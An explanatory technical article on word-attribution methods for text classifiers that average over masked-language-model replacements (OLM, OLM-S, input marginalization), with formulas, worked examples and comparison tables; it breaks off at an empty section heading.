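# Marginalizing removed words over masked language model predictions

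## What it means to remove a word from a model's input

Marginalizing a removed word is a way to estimate how much that word contributed to a text model's output. A second model, trained to guess hidden words, proposes words that could fill the same place. The first model processes the sentence once with each proposal. The average of its outputs, weighted by how likely each proposal is, serves as its output without the word. A large gap between that average and the output for the original sentence means the word mattered.

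Many explanation methods remove part of a model's input and observe how the output changes. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) identifies 26 of them, for images and tables as well as text. The methods differ in how they remove part of the input, which output they track, and how they turn the changes into a score. Removal is awkward for text because a sentence with a word missing is often no longer a proper sentence.

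### Tokens, probabilities and attribution scores

A neural network computes with numbers, so text must first be converted to numbers. A program called a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed list (the vocabulary). The model then looks up a vector for each token, called its embedding. There is no obviously right size for a token. Characters, words and whole sentences are all candidates, as Harbecke explains in *Explaining Natural Language Processing Classifiers with Occlusion and Language Modeling* (2021), but pieces of words let words with a common root share part of their representation. Google's language model BERT has a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, as Devlin, Chang and colleagues reported in *BERT* (2018).

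A text classifier takes a sequence of tokens and returns a probability for each of a fixed set of classes. In *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization*, Kim, Yi and colleagues (2020) describe a film-review classifier that returned a probability of 0.979 for the positive class on the sentence "It's also, clearly, great fun." The classifier whose output needs explaining is the explained model. An attribution score is a number that measures how far one token supports or opposes a given output.

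In 2008 Marko Robnik-Šikonja and Igor Kononenko proposed computing such a score as the model's probability for a class given the full input, minus its probability for the same class when one feature is unknown. A positive score means that the feature supported the class, and a negative score means that it counted against it. They also proposed a version that uses log-odds instead of probabilities. The log-odds of a probability p are log₂(p / (1 − p)), which is 0 when p is one half, 1 when the odds are two to one, and grows without limit as p approaches 1.

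When Kim and colleagues replaced the second comma in their sentence with a meaningless filler token, the probability fell from 0.979 to 0.890. That is a fall of 0.089 in probability and about 2.5 in log-odds. An equal fall in probability near the middle of the scale, from 0.545 to 0.456, would be only 0.5 in log-odds. The choice of scale cannot change the ranking of words within one sentence, because both scores shrink as the probability without the word rises. The choice matters when someone averages or compares scores across sentences.

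Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, used a third scale for neural text models. They took the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct label and measured its relative change when a word disappears:

score = (−log p without the word + log p with it) / (−log p with it)

(The printed formula has the opposite sign, but only this order fits the reported scores.) For a recurrent network on film reviews, "masterpiece" had the highest score, 104. Negative scores mark words that mislead the model. In "the smartest bonehead comedy of the summer", a strongly positive review, "bonehead" scored −0.82, so the network did better without it.

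### The output without the word

Each of these scores also needs the output without the word, which the explained model does not supply because it is a function on complete sequences. Harbecke and Alt (2020) write in *Considering Likelihood in NLP Classification Explanations with Occlusion and Language Modeling* that the output for an incomplete sequence is "not accurately defined" and needs to be approximated.

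Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko had three suggestions, which Zintgraf, Cohen and colleagues review in *Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions* (2017). One can label the feature as unknown, but few classifiers allow that. One can retrain the classifier without the feature, which is out of the question for a large network and thousands of features. Or one can average over the values that the feature might have had. Much of the work on text took cruder routes. For the word "masterpiece" in "It's a masterpiece." the main options look like this:

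| Method | What the explained model processes |
|---|---|
| Leave-one-out deletion | "It's a ." with nothing in the gap |
| Zero vector | the sentence with a row of zeros in place of the word's embedding |
| [PAD] | the sentence with the token that normally fills short texts up to a common length |
| [UNK] | the sentence with the token for words outside the vocabulary |
| [MASK] | the sentence with the token that hides words during BERT's training |
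| Average over replacements | "It's a classic.", "It's a failure." and so on, one after another |

Fixed-token replacement substitutes the same preset token, such as [PAD], [UNK] or [MASK], for every removed word in every sentence. Researchers do not always distinguish it from using the zero vector. Kim and colleagues use "zero" to mean [PAD], which is token number zero in BERT's vocabulary, and they describe Li and colleagues' erasure the same way. Attention masking instead leaves the word in place and blocks the other positions from drawing on it, which requires access to the inside of the model.

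None of these has become the standard. *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (2026) compares six ways of removing a token in a current model for images and text, and chooses attention masking for its own experiments. It leaves out methods that fill in a plausible replacement because their behaviour depends on the model that generates it. The same concern applies to averaging over replacement words.

Whether a token can represent missing input depends on how the model being explained was trained. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) uses [MASK] as the absent state for a model trained to fill in masks at every position, so that the token came to represent a lack of information. Models that predict text from left to right have no such state, and zero vectors and padding tokens are unfamiliar input to them. Classifiers built on BERT fall in between, because [MASK] appears throughout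 BERT's pretraining on general text but never in the fine-tuning that turns it into a classifier.

### Lost information or a strange input

An input is out-of-distribution when it does not come from the distribution of texts that the model learned from. "It's a ." is an example. Harbecke and Alt consider a sentiment classifier that takes broken grammar as a sign of a negative review. Deleting almost any word from a positive sentence would lower the positive probability and make every word seem important, while deleting words from a negative sentence would change nothing and make none seem important. These scores would reflect how the classifier handles syntax and might have nothing to do with the sentiment of the words. Kim and colleagues also expect deletion to inflate scores in general, because neural networks tend to return lower probabilities for unfamiliar inputs. They interpret the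 fall to 0.890 after deleting just a comma as a result of this.

The best-known measurement of the effect comes from images. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each picture with a constant value. An image classifier's accuracy fell from 76.68% on clean pictures to 0.5% on the altered ones. A new classifier trained on pictures with the same damage reached 63.53%. Evidently, most of the information needed for the task had survived, and the first classifier failed largely because it had not been trained on such pictures. The two figures do not exactly separate the effect of lost information from that of unfamiliar input, though, because the retrained classifier may rely on pixels that the first one ignored.

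Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) object to this framing in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*. They argue that, for a single trained model, a drop in the output is unambiguously caused by replacing the features. Asking what the model would have done if inputs with missing words had been familiar to it means asking about a different model.

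Their own objection is that scores from strange inputs depend on factors nobody expects. Suppose someone trains BERT to classify the sentiment of single words and then scores each word by replacing it with [MASK]. Every score then depends on the model's output for [MASK] alone. Because the training data contained no such input, the random starting weights and the training settings largely determine that output. This argument seems stronger because it doesn't require a hypothetical second model. It also implies that a better replacement method would have to produce inputs on which the model's output reflects what it learned from data.

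The problem persists with newer models. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, call the systematic skew that placeholders introduce "missingness bias". They measure it as the change in how often a model predicts each class when random parts of its inputs are removed. Their tests include Llama-3.1-8B, a language model, answering medical questions with some words replaced by a dummy string. They report that replacement-based remedies performed inconsistently, but for text they tried only plain deletion and did not test averaging over plausible words.

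### What a masked language model returns

Averaging over plausible words requires a model that assigns them probabilities, and BERT's training produces one. Devlin and colleagues trained BERT on about 3.3 billion words from books and English Wikipedia. The procedure selects 15% of the tokens in each sequence at random. It replaces 80% of those with [MASK] and 10% with a random token, and leaves the other 10% unchanged. BERT then predicts the original token at each selected position from the words on both sides, and training adjusts its weights to make that token more probable. The random and unchanged tokens are included to reduce the mismatch with fine-tuning, where [MASK] never occurs.

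After this training, BERT can take a sentence with [MASK] at one position and output a probability for each of the 30,000 tokens in its vocabulary. These probabilities sum to one and form the replacement distribution for that position. The original word is one of the candidates, and its probability depends only on the context because [MASK] has replaced it in the input.

### The identity behind the average

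Write y for a class, "rest" for the sentence with one position left open, and w for a token that could fill it. Exactly one token fills the position, so the probability of y given the rest is the sum of the probabilities of y occurring together with each possible w:

p(y | rest) = Σ over w of p(y, w | rest)

By the product rule, each term is the probability of w times the probability of y once w is in place:

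p(y | rest) = Σ over w of p(y | w, rest) × p(w | rest)

This averaging is called marginalization. The first factor is the explained model's output with w in the gap, and the second is the replacement distribution. In the comma example, Kim and colleagues found that "a" had a probability of 0.009 in the gap and left the classifier's output at 0.977, while "not" reduced the output to 0.457 but had a probability of only 0.002. "Not" therefore lowers the average by only about 0.001. Zintgraf and colleagues had already averaged over replacement pixels in images this way, drawing them from a distribution that depends on the surrounding patch.

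Marginalization also differs slightly from deletion in what it measures. It keeps the word's position and measures how the output would differ if the word there were unknown, rather than absent. The sum therefore includes only sentences with exactly one word in that position.

Covert and colleagues argue that averaging the model's output over the conditional distribution, p(w | rest), is the only way of removing features that is consistent with the axioms of probability. Such an average always lies between the lowest and highest outputs for the completed sentences. The output for a sentence containing [PAD] can fall below that range, in which case no set of probabilities for the missing word could produce it.

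The identity is exact only when both factors belong to one joint distribution over texts and classes. The classifier supplies the first factor but doesn't model which texts are likely. OLM and input marginalization, the two 2020 methods that apply the idea to text, take the second factor from BERT. The result is still a proper average over real words, but it equals the intended probability only if BERT's predictions match the intended distribution of texts, presumably the one the classifier learned from. The two may differ, since BERT learned from books and an encyclopedia and the classifier perhaps from film reviews.

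A word's score can change substantially with the language model, even when the explained model and the sentence stay the same. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a classifier returns 0.99 for "It's a masterpiece.", 0.95 with "classic" and 0.05 with "failure", and that these three words are the only candidates. A language model that gives them probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 yields an average of 0.69, so "masterpiece" scores 0.99 − 0.69 = 0.30. One that gives them 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6 yields an average of 0.42 and a score of 0.57. Harbecke and Alt acknowledge that the language model is an approximation and can propose words that are grammatical but make no sense for the task, and sometimes ungrammatical ones.

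### Faithfulness and plausibility

Suppose a method gives a comma in "It's also, clearly, great fun" a score near zero. Most people would find that score reasonable. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to humans, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects how the model reached its output. If the classifier does rely on commas, perhaps because positive reviews in its training data had more of them, a high score for the comma would be faithful but would look like a mistake to most people.

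Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate the danger with a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and a persuasive explanation that misrepresents the model. They also imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is correct and random punctuation when it is not. The highlights would help people make better decisions, although they have no connection to the model's reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore want tests of faithfulness to exclude all human judgement, including comparisons with human-provided labels, which measure plausibility.

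They also doubt that any explanation is perfectly faithful and propose treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, as *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) does. A common way to measure the degree is to erase the words with the highest scores and check whether the output changes, but the tester must then also decide what to put in the gap. Hase and colleagues apply their objection to these tests as well. If the altered text is unfamiliar to the model, the random seed can affect both the explanation and its grade.

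## First uses of language models to fill in words, 2019 and early 2020

*Towards Hierarchical Importance Attribution* (Jin, Du and colleagues, 2019) introduced sampling and occlusion, which scores a phrase by replacing it with padding and using a language model to resample the words around it. In April 2020, Harbecke and Alt published occlusion with language modeling (OLM), which instead resamples the word being scored and keeps the surrounding words unchanged.

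### Sampling the words around a phrase

Jin and colleagues wanted to show how a classifier builds up the sentiment of a sentence from its words and phrases. Ordinary occlusion makes this difficult because a word's score depends on its neighbours. If a sentence contains "not interesting", removing "interesting" makes the output less negative, so "interesting" gets a negative score. That score is accurate for the sentence, but it doesn't show how the classifier treats "interesting" on its own, which we need to know to measure the effect of "not".

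Their solution is to average over contexts. Take the word "very" in "The film is very interesting", with a context of one word on each side. A language model proposes other words in place of "is" and "interesting". For each proposal, the classifier processes the sentence once with "very" and once with padding instead of "very". The score is the average difference:

score(phrase) = average over sampled contexts of [ s(context, phrase, rest) − s(context, padding, rest) ]

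Here "context" is the sampled neighbours and "rest" is the remainder of the original sentence. The function s is the classifier's raw score for a class, before conversion to a probability. In their experiments, Jin and colleagues drew 20 samples of 10 neighbouring words from a small recurrent language model that they trained on the classifier's training data.

They tested the method on SST-2, a set of film-review sentences labeled positive or negative. For a BERT classifier, the word scores correlated at 0.63 with the coefficients of a linear model that ignores word order, compared with only 0.22 for padding without resampling the context. For phrases, the correlation with human sentiment ratings rose from 0.41 to 0.66. These figures are weak evidence of faithfulness, though. A linear coefficient is the same in every sentence, so a score averaged over many contexts should match it better,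 regardless of how well the score describes what the model does with one particular sentence.

Averaging over contexts is useful for some purposes. *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation* (2020) averages these scores over a test set to list the words that push a classifier most strongly towards the label "hate speech".

Stremmel, Hill and colleagues (2022), in *Extend and Explain*, later pointed out that a good language model will propose neighbours similar to the original ones, so the resampling removes little of the dependence on context. Resampling is also slow. Their alternative hides random blocks of text many times and compares the outputs with and without each block hidden. Two clinicians, who did not know which method had selected which passage, judged about 1.7 times as many of its passages informative for a diagnosis, and it ran up to 100 times faster.

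### Sampling the word itself

OLM applies the marginalization identity to one word at a time:

score(word) = f(sentence) − Σ over v of p(v | rest) × f(rest with v in the gap)

Here f is the explained model's probability for a class, v is a possible replacement and p(v | rest) is the replacement distribution. Harbecke and Alt estimate the sum by sampling:

1. Hide one word or punctuation mark from BERT base, the smaller of the two original BERT models.
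2. Draw 100 replacements from BERT's predictions. The same word can come up several times.
3. Run the explained model on the sentence with each replacement and average the outputs, counting each one as often as BERT proposed it.
4. Subtract the average from the output for the original sentence, then move on to the next word.

The model being explained needs to run only once for each different word drawn from BERT. For the full stop in "good film, but very glum." all 100 draws were full stops, so one run is enough. Outputs between 0 and 1 have a standard deviation of at most 0.5, so the average over 100 independently sampled replacements has a standard error of at most 0.05.

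Scores lie between −1 and 1, but the range for any one sentence is narrower. If the original probability is 0.98, no word can score below −0.02, because no replacement can raise the probability above 1. So when a prediction is confident, no word can count as strong evidence against the predicted class. The same limit applies to leave-one-out deletion.

The sampling and occlusion formula estimates what a phrase contributes across the contexts where it might appear, while the OLM formula estimates how much it matters that this exact sentence uses this word rather than another likely one.

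Harbecke and Alt also define a companion measure, OLM-S, where the S stands for sensitivity. It is the standard deviation of the explained model's output over the replacements:

OLM-S = √( Σ over v of p(v | rest) × (f(rest with v in the gap) − μ)² )

where μ is the average from the OLM formula. The original word appears nowhere in this expression. BERT predicts from the context alone, and the explained model's output for the original sentence plays no part. In the invented "masterpiece" example, the outputs with "masterpiece", "classic" and "failure" were 0.99, 0.95 and 0.05, and their average under the first language model was 0.69. OLM-S is then 0.42 for the last word, whichever of the three the author wrote. The OLM score is 0.30 for "masterpiece" but would be −0.64 for "failure". Harbecke therefore doesn't regard OLM-S as a measure of a word's relevance. It can show that a word with a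 score near zero stands in a place where other words would have changed the output.

### Broken grammar as evidence

The main argument for resampling the word uses an imagined classifier that treats broken grammar as a sign of a negative review. If it gives every broken sentence a positive probability of 0.05, deleting either "a" or "masterpiece" from "It's a masterpiece." lowers that probability by 0.94, while deleting "failure" from "It's a failure." doesn't change it. With OLM, "a" would score close to zero in both sentences because its likely replacements, such as "the" or "another", keep the sentence grammatical. "Failure" would score 0.64 for the negative class.

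This is a thought experiment, and Harbecke and Alt do not establish how many real classifiers behave this way. Jin and colleagues built a classifier with a related flaw. They trained a recurrent network on SST-2 and added isolated words with reversed labels to the training data. The network classified ordinary sentences as accurately as before. But when they scored each word by running it through the network alone, the scores had a correlation of −0.38 with the linear coefficients. The correlation for their own method stayed above 0.60. Accuracy on normal text therefore does not guarantee reliable output on fragments. The experiment does not show whether ordinary training leads to similar behaviour on a sentence with one gap.

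### "Forced, familiar and thoroughly condescending"

Harbecke and Alt illustrate the difference with this sentence from SST-2. The explained model is RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, which they trained further to classify sentiment. It correctly classified the sentence as negative. OLM and OLM-S gave the word "forced" a high score, while deletion, [UNK] and three gradient-based methods did not. These are the most frequent of BERT's 100 replacements for it:

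| Replacement for "forced" | Times drawn | Probability of negative |
|---|---|---|
| familiar | 9 | 1 |
| warm | 4 | 0.0007 |
| ancient | 3 | 0.074 |
| cold | 3 | 1 |
| bold | 2 | 0.63 |
| young | 2 | 0.99 |
| real | 2 | 0.0065 |
| low, old, quiet, yes | 2 each | 1 |
| beautiful, nice, perfect, sweet, wonderful | 2 each | below 0.001 |

The list accounts for 43 of the 100 draws. The classification changed to positive in 19 of these, and the average probability of negative across all 43 is 0.55. The original probability of negative must have been very close to 1, because deleting one of the other words lowered it by an amount that rounds to 1. These 43 draws alone would therefore give "forced" a score of about 0.45.

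Deletion and OLM can both be right about "forced". Without it, the rest of the sentence is apparently enough for a negative classification, so deletion changes little. Replacing it with "wonderful" makes the classification positive, despite "thoroughly condescending". "Forced" matters in the sense that it rules out words that would have reversed the result. The example doesn't show that broken grammar distorted the deletion scores. The deletion that lowered the negative probability by 1 did the reverse of what a broken sentence would do to the imagined classifier's output.

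The list also shows weaknesses in the sampling. BERT's most frequent proposal produces "familiar, familiar and thoroughly condescending", which few reviewers would write, and that proposal keeps the average high.

In a second example, from Harbecke's thesis, RoBERTa gave "good film, but very glum." a positive probability of 0.98. Deletion and [UNK] assigned almost all the importance to "good". OLM also gave "glum" a positive score, because it is milder than "bad", the most common replacement. BERT proposed "bad" in 26 of 100 draws, and it reduced the positive probability to 0.003. Harbecke acknowledges that resampling one word at a time cannot properly assess a structure like "good … but … glum", in which two of the words already constrain the third.

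### The class zero-sum axiom

Some researchers judge explanation methods by axioms, properties that every acceptable method should have. Harbecke and Alt proposed a new one, the class zero-sum axiom, which requires each token's scores to add up to zero over all classes. If a token scored 0.3 for both positive and negative sentiment, a reader could not tell which of the two it supports. OLM satisfies the axiom because the class probabilities add up to 1 both for the original sentence and when averaged over the replacements, so the differences add up to 0. Sampling and occlusion may not satisfy it because it uses raw scores, which have no fixed sum.

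They contrast this with completeness, which in their version requires the scores of all tokens for a class to add up to the model's probability for that class. No method can satisfy both, because the scores of all tokens for all classes must add up to 0 under class zero-sum and 1 under completeness. Harbecke prefers class zero-sum, arguing that completeness forces a method to assign positive scores even when the model has found no information in the input for any class.

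The contradiction depends on that version of completeness. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) instead requires the scores to add up to the output for the input minus the output for a baseline, such as a row of zero vectors. The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) uses the same definition. Summed over all classes, this difference is 1 − 1 = 0, so the contradiction disappears. Integrated gradients, the method Sundararajan and colleagues proposed, adds up the model's gradients along a straight line from the baseline to the input. It satisfies both axioms when applied to class probabilities.

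Harbecke and Alt prove that OLM has other desirable properties. For example, two models with identical outputs always get identical scores, and a weighted combination of models gets the same weighted combination of their scores. But leave-one-out deletion has all of these properties too, because it also takes the difference between two outputs. The theoretical case for OLM over deletion therefore depends on whether OLM's inputs are more natural, which can't be determined from these properties.

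### Agreement with other methods

If OLM produced nearly the same scores as deletion, there would be little reason to pay for the extra computation. That was a real possibility. A strong classifier might recognise that a word is missing and respond much as if it had averaged over the likely candidates. Harbecke and Alt checked this on three tasks with RoBERTa classifiers. SST-2 was one. In MNLI the classifier decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In CoLA it decides whether a sentence is grammatically acceptable. For each input they calculated the Pearson correlation between two methods' scores for its words, and then averaged over all inputs. Harbecke's thesis gives the full set of comparisons:

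| Scores compared | MNLI | SST-2 | CoLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLM and deletion | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| OLM and [UNK] | 0.58 | 0.47 | 0.21 |
| OLM and size of gradient | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| OLM and gradient × input | −0.03 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| OLM and integrated gradients | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Deletion and [UNK] | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.35 |
| OLM and OLM-S | 0.61 | 0.78 | 0.56 |

Gradients measure how the output responds to tiny changes in the word embeddings. Harbecke and Alt object to using them for text, because a slightly changed embedding no longer corresponds to any word.

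The OLM scores clearly differ from the others, and deletion and [UNK] agree more with each other than either does with OLM. Perhaps the most surprising result is in the last row, where, on all three tasks, OLM agrees with OLM-S, which ignores the original word, at least as well as it does with deletion. This is probably in large part because the classifiers are confident. Suppose the original output is 1, every replacement gives either 0 or 1, and a fraction q of the replacements drawn reverse the classification. The OLM score is then q and the OLM-S score is √(q(1 − q)), so both rise until half of the draws reverse the classification.

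None of these correlations can show that OLM is better, because nobody knows the correct scores. Harbecke suggests that sensible methods should have correlations well above 0 but below 1, but deletion scores with random noise added could also meet this criterion. Low agreement is also common among explanation methods. In *Order in the Court*, Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2021) found an average rank correlation of only 0.11 among established methods on DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, compared with 0.43 on a recurrent network. They conclude that, without a known correct ranking, a correlation shows only whether two rankings are similar. *A Song of (Dis)agreement* (2022) adds that assuming a single ideal explanation is unjustified.

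Sarpong and Commey go further and consider the question of which of two methods is correct usually ill-posed, since each method makes different assumptions. That seems right for the word "forced", where deletion and OLM measure different things. But experiments could still test the narrower claim that deletion scores partly reflect a classifier's response to broken sentences, because that claim is about how models behave.

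Jin and colleagues came closest to such an experiment at the time. In an appendix to the 2020 version of their paper, they considered filling the phrase's own position with a second round of sampling instead of padding, which is the idea behind OLM. They found no evidence that it improved performance. They gave no figures, and they mainly measured agreement with linear coefficients and human ratings, so their result is only weak evidence about faithfulness.

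### When the language model corrects the sentence

The low correlations on CoLA probably arise because BERT learned mostly from grammatical text and tends to propose words that make a sentence grammatical. In "The person confessed responsible." it proposed "was" for "confessed", which reduced the probability of "unacceptable" from at least 0.9 to 0.0004. OLM can therefore identify words that make a sentence unacceptable. However, BERT's proposals rarely make an acceptable sentence unacceptable, so OLM will usually miss the words that keep it acceptable.

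Harbecke measured the effect on sentences that RoBERTa had classified correctly with a probability of at least 0.9. The average word score was 0.275 in the 165 unacceptable sentences and 0.038 in the 678 acceptable ones. Deletion and [UNK] tended to give higher scores in acceptable sentences, since they make those sentences ungrammatical. Harbecke cautions that the two kinds of sentence need not have similar scores. Still, he concludes that BERT's predictions are a poor approximation of the data for this task, in which the classifier must also handle ungrammatical sentences.

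He also tried OLM on pairs of sentences in which the verb determines what is acceptable, such as "david edited the chapter" and "the chapter edited". In the unacceptable sentences, verbs averaged a score of 0.400, against 0.115 for all words. In the acceptable ones, verbs averaged 0.096, against 0.043 for all words. These results are reassuring, but the test measures agreement with a linguist's expectations and does not compare OLM with deletion.

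Harbecke and Alt do not consider their experiments exhaustive, and they write that no general evaluation for explanation methods exists. Harbecke reasons that the truth about a model's decision is only in the model, and that most objective tests can be turned into explanation methods that score perfectly on them. For instance, a test that deletes words and records the change in output would favour deletion scores.

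Other limits come from replacing only one word. When a verb is replaced, the preposition after it stays in place and restricts which verbs BERT can propose, even though the writer would have chosen the two together. In long texts, a single replacement may hardly affect the output. Replacing several words at once would avoid this, but Harbecke expects the language model's errors to accumulate. He also suggests a way to handle replacements that are grammatical but wrong for the task: training another network to estimate whether a sentence could have come from the dataset, and using its estimates to choose or reweight the replacements.

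## Input marginalization, November 2020

In November 2020, seven months after OLM, Kim and colleagues published input marginalization (IM). Like OLM, IM averages over BERT's proposals, but it compares the average with the original output in log-odds. The two groups seem to have worked independently, since Kim and colleagues do not cite OLM and write that, to their knowledge, nobody had yet raised the out-of-distribution problem for text. They adapted a method for images in which a neural network models the likely pixel values, replacing that network with BERT.

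### The algorithm

The IM score of a token is

score(token) = log-odds( f(sentence) ) − log-odds( Σ over v of p(v | rest) × f(rest with v in the gap) )

The symbols are the same as in the OLM formula. This difference in log-odds is known as the weight of evidence, and Zintgraf and colleagues had already used it for images. The computation has six steps:

1. Replace the token with [MASK] and run BERT once. This gives a probability for each of the 30,522 tokens in its vocabulary.
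2. Keep only the candidates whose probability exceeds a threshold, which was 0.00001 in the experiments.
3. Put each remaining candidate in the gap and run the explained model.
4. Multiply each output by BERT's probability for that candidate, add up the products and divide by the total probability of the candidates kept.
5. Subtract the log-odds of this average from the log-odds of the original output.
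6. Move on to the next token.

The division in step 4 is easy to miss because Kim and colleagues include it in their formula for the shortened sum but not in their pseudocode. Without it, the discarded candidates count as if the explained model had returned a probability of zero for them. Suppose the kept candidates have a total probability of 0.99 and the output is 0.979 for every one of them. The token makes no difference and should score 0, but the undivided sum is 0.969 and the score is 0.57.

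Mehta, Patwardhan and colleagues rebuilt the method from scratch in a student project, *Interpretation of NLP Models with Input Marginalization*, and included the division. They also note that with two classes, the log-odds (in natural logarithms) are the difference between the classifier's two raw scores. Using the raw scores avoids the infinite log-odds that can arise when a very confident classifier's probability rounds to exactly 1.

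### The second comma in "great fun"

Kim and colleagues illustrate the method with the second comma in "It's also, clearly, great fun." They give BERT's probabilities for "a" and "not" in that position. The calculation below assumes that the comma has all the remaining probability.

| Token in the gap | BERT's probability | Positive probability from the classifier | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| , | 0.989 (assumed) | 0.979 | 0.9682 |
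| a | 0.009 | 0.977 | 0.0088 |
| not | 0.002 | 0.457 | 0.0009 |
| Total | 1 | | 0.9779 |

The original probability of 0.979 corresponds to log-odds of 5.54, and the average of 0.9779 corresponds to 5.47. The comma's score is the difference, about 0.07 bits, where one bit is a doubling of the odds. Replacing the comma with [PAD] gives a score of 2.5 bits. [PAD] reduces the odds from 47:1 to 8:1, while marginalization reduces them only to 44:1.

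The result depends somewhat on the assumption about the comma. If other words had a total probability of 0.01 and the classifier returned 0.5 for each, the score would be 0.36 bits. That is five times as high but still a seventh of the score with [PAD].

IM averages the probabilities first and then takes the log-odds. Averaging the log-odds of the three outputs instead would give 5.53, and the comma would score only 0.01 bits. The scores differ because "not" lowers the average probability by 0.001, and near a probability of 1 even such a small drop noticeably changes the log-odds. Only averaging first agrees with the marginalization identity, in which the sum over replacements is a probability.

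### Differences from OLM

With the same figures, the OLM formula gives the comma a score of 0.001. OLM draws its 100 replacements at random instead of going through the list. With these probabilities, all 100 draws would be commas about a third of the time, and the score would then be exactly 0. "Not" would appear at least once in about 18% of runs, and a single appearance would raise the score to about 0.005. IM always includes "not", weighted by its probability, so it gives the same score every time.

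The choice of scale affects how strong the opposing evidence appears. *Double Trouble* (Pham, Bui and colleagues, 2021) gives IM scores for a review of an "intriguing documentary" that is "emotionally diluted" by its "least interesting subject". Their BERT classifier gave the review a negative probability of 0.80. "Least" scored 9.00 and "intriguing" scored −7.29, so the two words look almost equally strong in opposite directions. These scores imply that the average negative probability was about 0.008 without "least" and 0.998 without "intriguing". The difference in probability would be 0.79 for "least" but only −0.20 for "intriguing", because a probability of 0.80 can rise by at most 0.20.

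A drawback is that IM usually violates Harbecke and Alt's class zero-sum axiom when there are three classes. The axiom requires a token's scores for all classes to add up to 0, as IM's scores do with two classes. Suppose the probabilities of three classes are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 for the original text and 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 on average without the token. The IM scores are 2.58, −1.95 and −1.95, which add up to −1.31. OLM's scores are 0.4, −0.2 and −0.2, which add up to 0.

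### Scoring several tokens at once

The second comma is probably so predictable because the first one has already opened an aside around "clearly". If both positions were open, BERT could propose something like "It's also quite clearly just great fun." Kim and colleagues therefore extend the sum to two or more tokens. For two tokens v and w, with "rest" now standing for the sentence with both positions open, the formula is

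p(y | rest) = Σ over v and w of p(y | v, w, rest) × p(v | w, rest) × p(w | rest)

The last two factors come from the chain rule, which splits the probability of a pair into the probability of one token and the probability of the other given the first. In practice, one masks both positions and takes BERT's probabilities for w, then fills in each candidate for w and runs BERT again, with only the other position masked, to get the probabilities for v.

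The second run is needed because the two words have to fit together. Suppose BERT assigns equal probability to "New York" and "Los Angeles" in "She moved to ___ ___ last year." Filling the gaps independently would produce "New Angeles" or "Los York" half the time. With the chain rule, BERT predicts the second word given the first.

The computation grows quickly with the number of positions. The full sum over two positions has about 930 million pairs. Using 791 candidates for each position, the average at the threshold Kim and colleagues chose, would still leave about 626,000 pairs, and the explained model has to process every one. They say the method works the same way for more than two tokens, but their experiments only score single tokens.

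In theory, the order in which the gaps are filled should not matter, because the chain rule gives the same result in any order for a true probability distribution. BERT's predictions are not guaranteed to have this property. *Inconsistencies in Masked Language Models* (2023) explains that a masked language model supplies far more conditional probabilities than are needed to define one joint distribution, and nothing guarantees that these are consistent with each other.

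With a vocabulary of two words, there are four possible two-word texts, so three numbers determine the joint distribution. A model that predicts from left to right gives exactly three probabilities. A masked language model gives four with one word hidden, one for each combination of position and visible neighbour, and two more with both words hidden.

*CONTESTS* (2024) gives an extreme, invented example with the words "yes" and "no". When the model predicts the second word before the first, it gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 as the second word and, given that word, 0.9 as the first. When it predicts the first word before the second, both probabilities are 0.1. The probability of "yes yes" is therefore 0.81 in one order and 0.01 in the other. *CONTESTS* also shows that a masked model built from simple counts of word sequences would give the same probability in either order. But the example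 illustrates how the IM score of a phrase could depend on an arbitrary choice of order, which Kim and colleagues do not discuss.

### Reducing the number of candidates

Even for one token, the full sum requires 30,522 runs of the explained model. For a sentence of 20 tokens, that is about 610,000 runs. Most candidates are so improbable that they hardly affect the average, which is why step 2 discards them. Kim and colleagues compared several thresholds with the simpler rule of keeping a fixed number of the most probable candidates:

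| Candidates kept | Average number per token | Share of the vocabulary | Correlation with the full sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability above 0.000001 | 3,186 | 10.4% | 0.9999 |
| Probability above 0.00001 | 791 | 2.6% | 0.9999 |
| Probability above 0.0001 | 171 | 0.6% | 0.9988 |
| Probability above 0.001 | 33 | 0.1% | 0.9928 |
| 1,000 most probable | 1,000 | 3.3% | 0.9958 |
| 100 most probable | 100 | 0.3% | 0.9823 |

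They chose 0.00001, which brings the 20-token sentence down to about 16,000 runs. OLM needs at most 2,000, but its results have some random error. The explained model can process many candidates in one batch, so the time does not grow in proportion to the number of runs.

A probability threshold works better than a fixed number of candidates because the number of plausible words varies by position. The threshold keeps only a handful of candidates where BERT gives one word nearly all the probability, and far more where many words would fit. A threshold of 0.0001 came closer to the full sum than the 1,000 most probable candidates did, with about a sixth of the runs.

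Discarded candidates can hold substantial probability together even if each one is improbable. At a threshold of 0.00001, 30,000 discarded tokens could in principle hold up to 0.3 of the probability. The evidence that the loss was harmless in practice is the correlations, which measure only agreement with the full sum, not whether the full sum is a good explanation.

Cutting the list much further changes the scores. Pham and colleagues kept only the ten most probable candidates, which on SST-2 held an average of 81% of the probability. Within a sentence, the resulting scores correlated with those from the 0.00001 threshold at 0.72 on average. In the documentary review, the score for "emotionally" rose from 0.40 to 4.08, although the correlation for that sentence as a whole was 0.95. They found that the two versions led to the same conclusions about IM and used the ten-candidate version, which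 needs less computation, in their own tests.

### Models and examples

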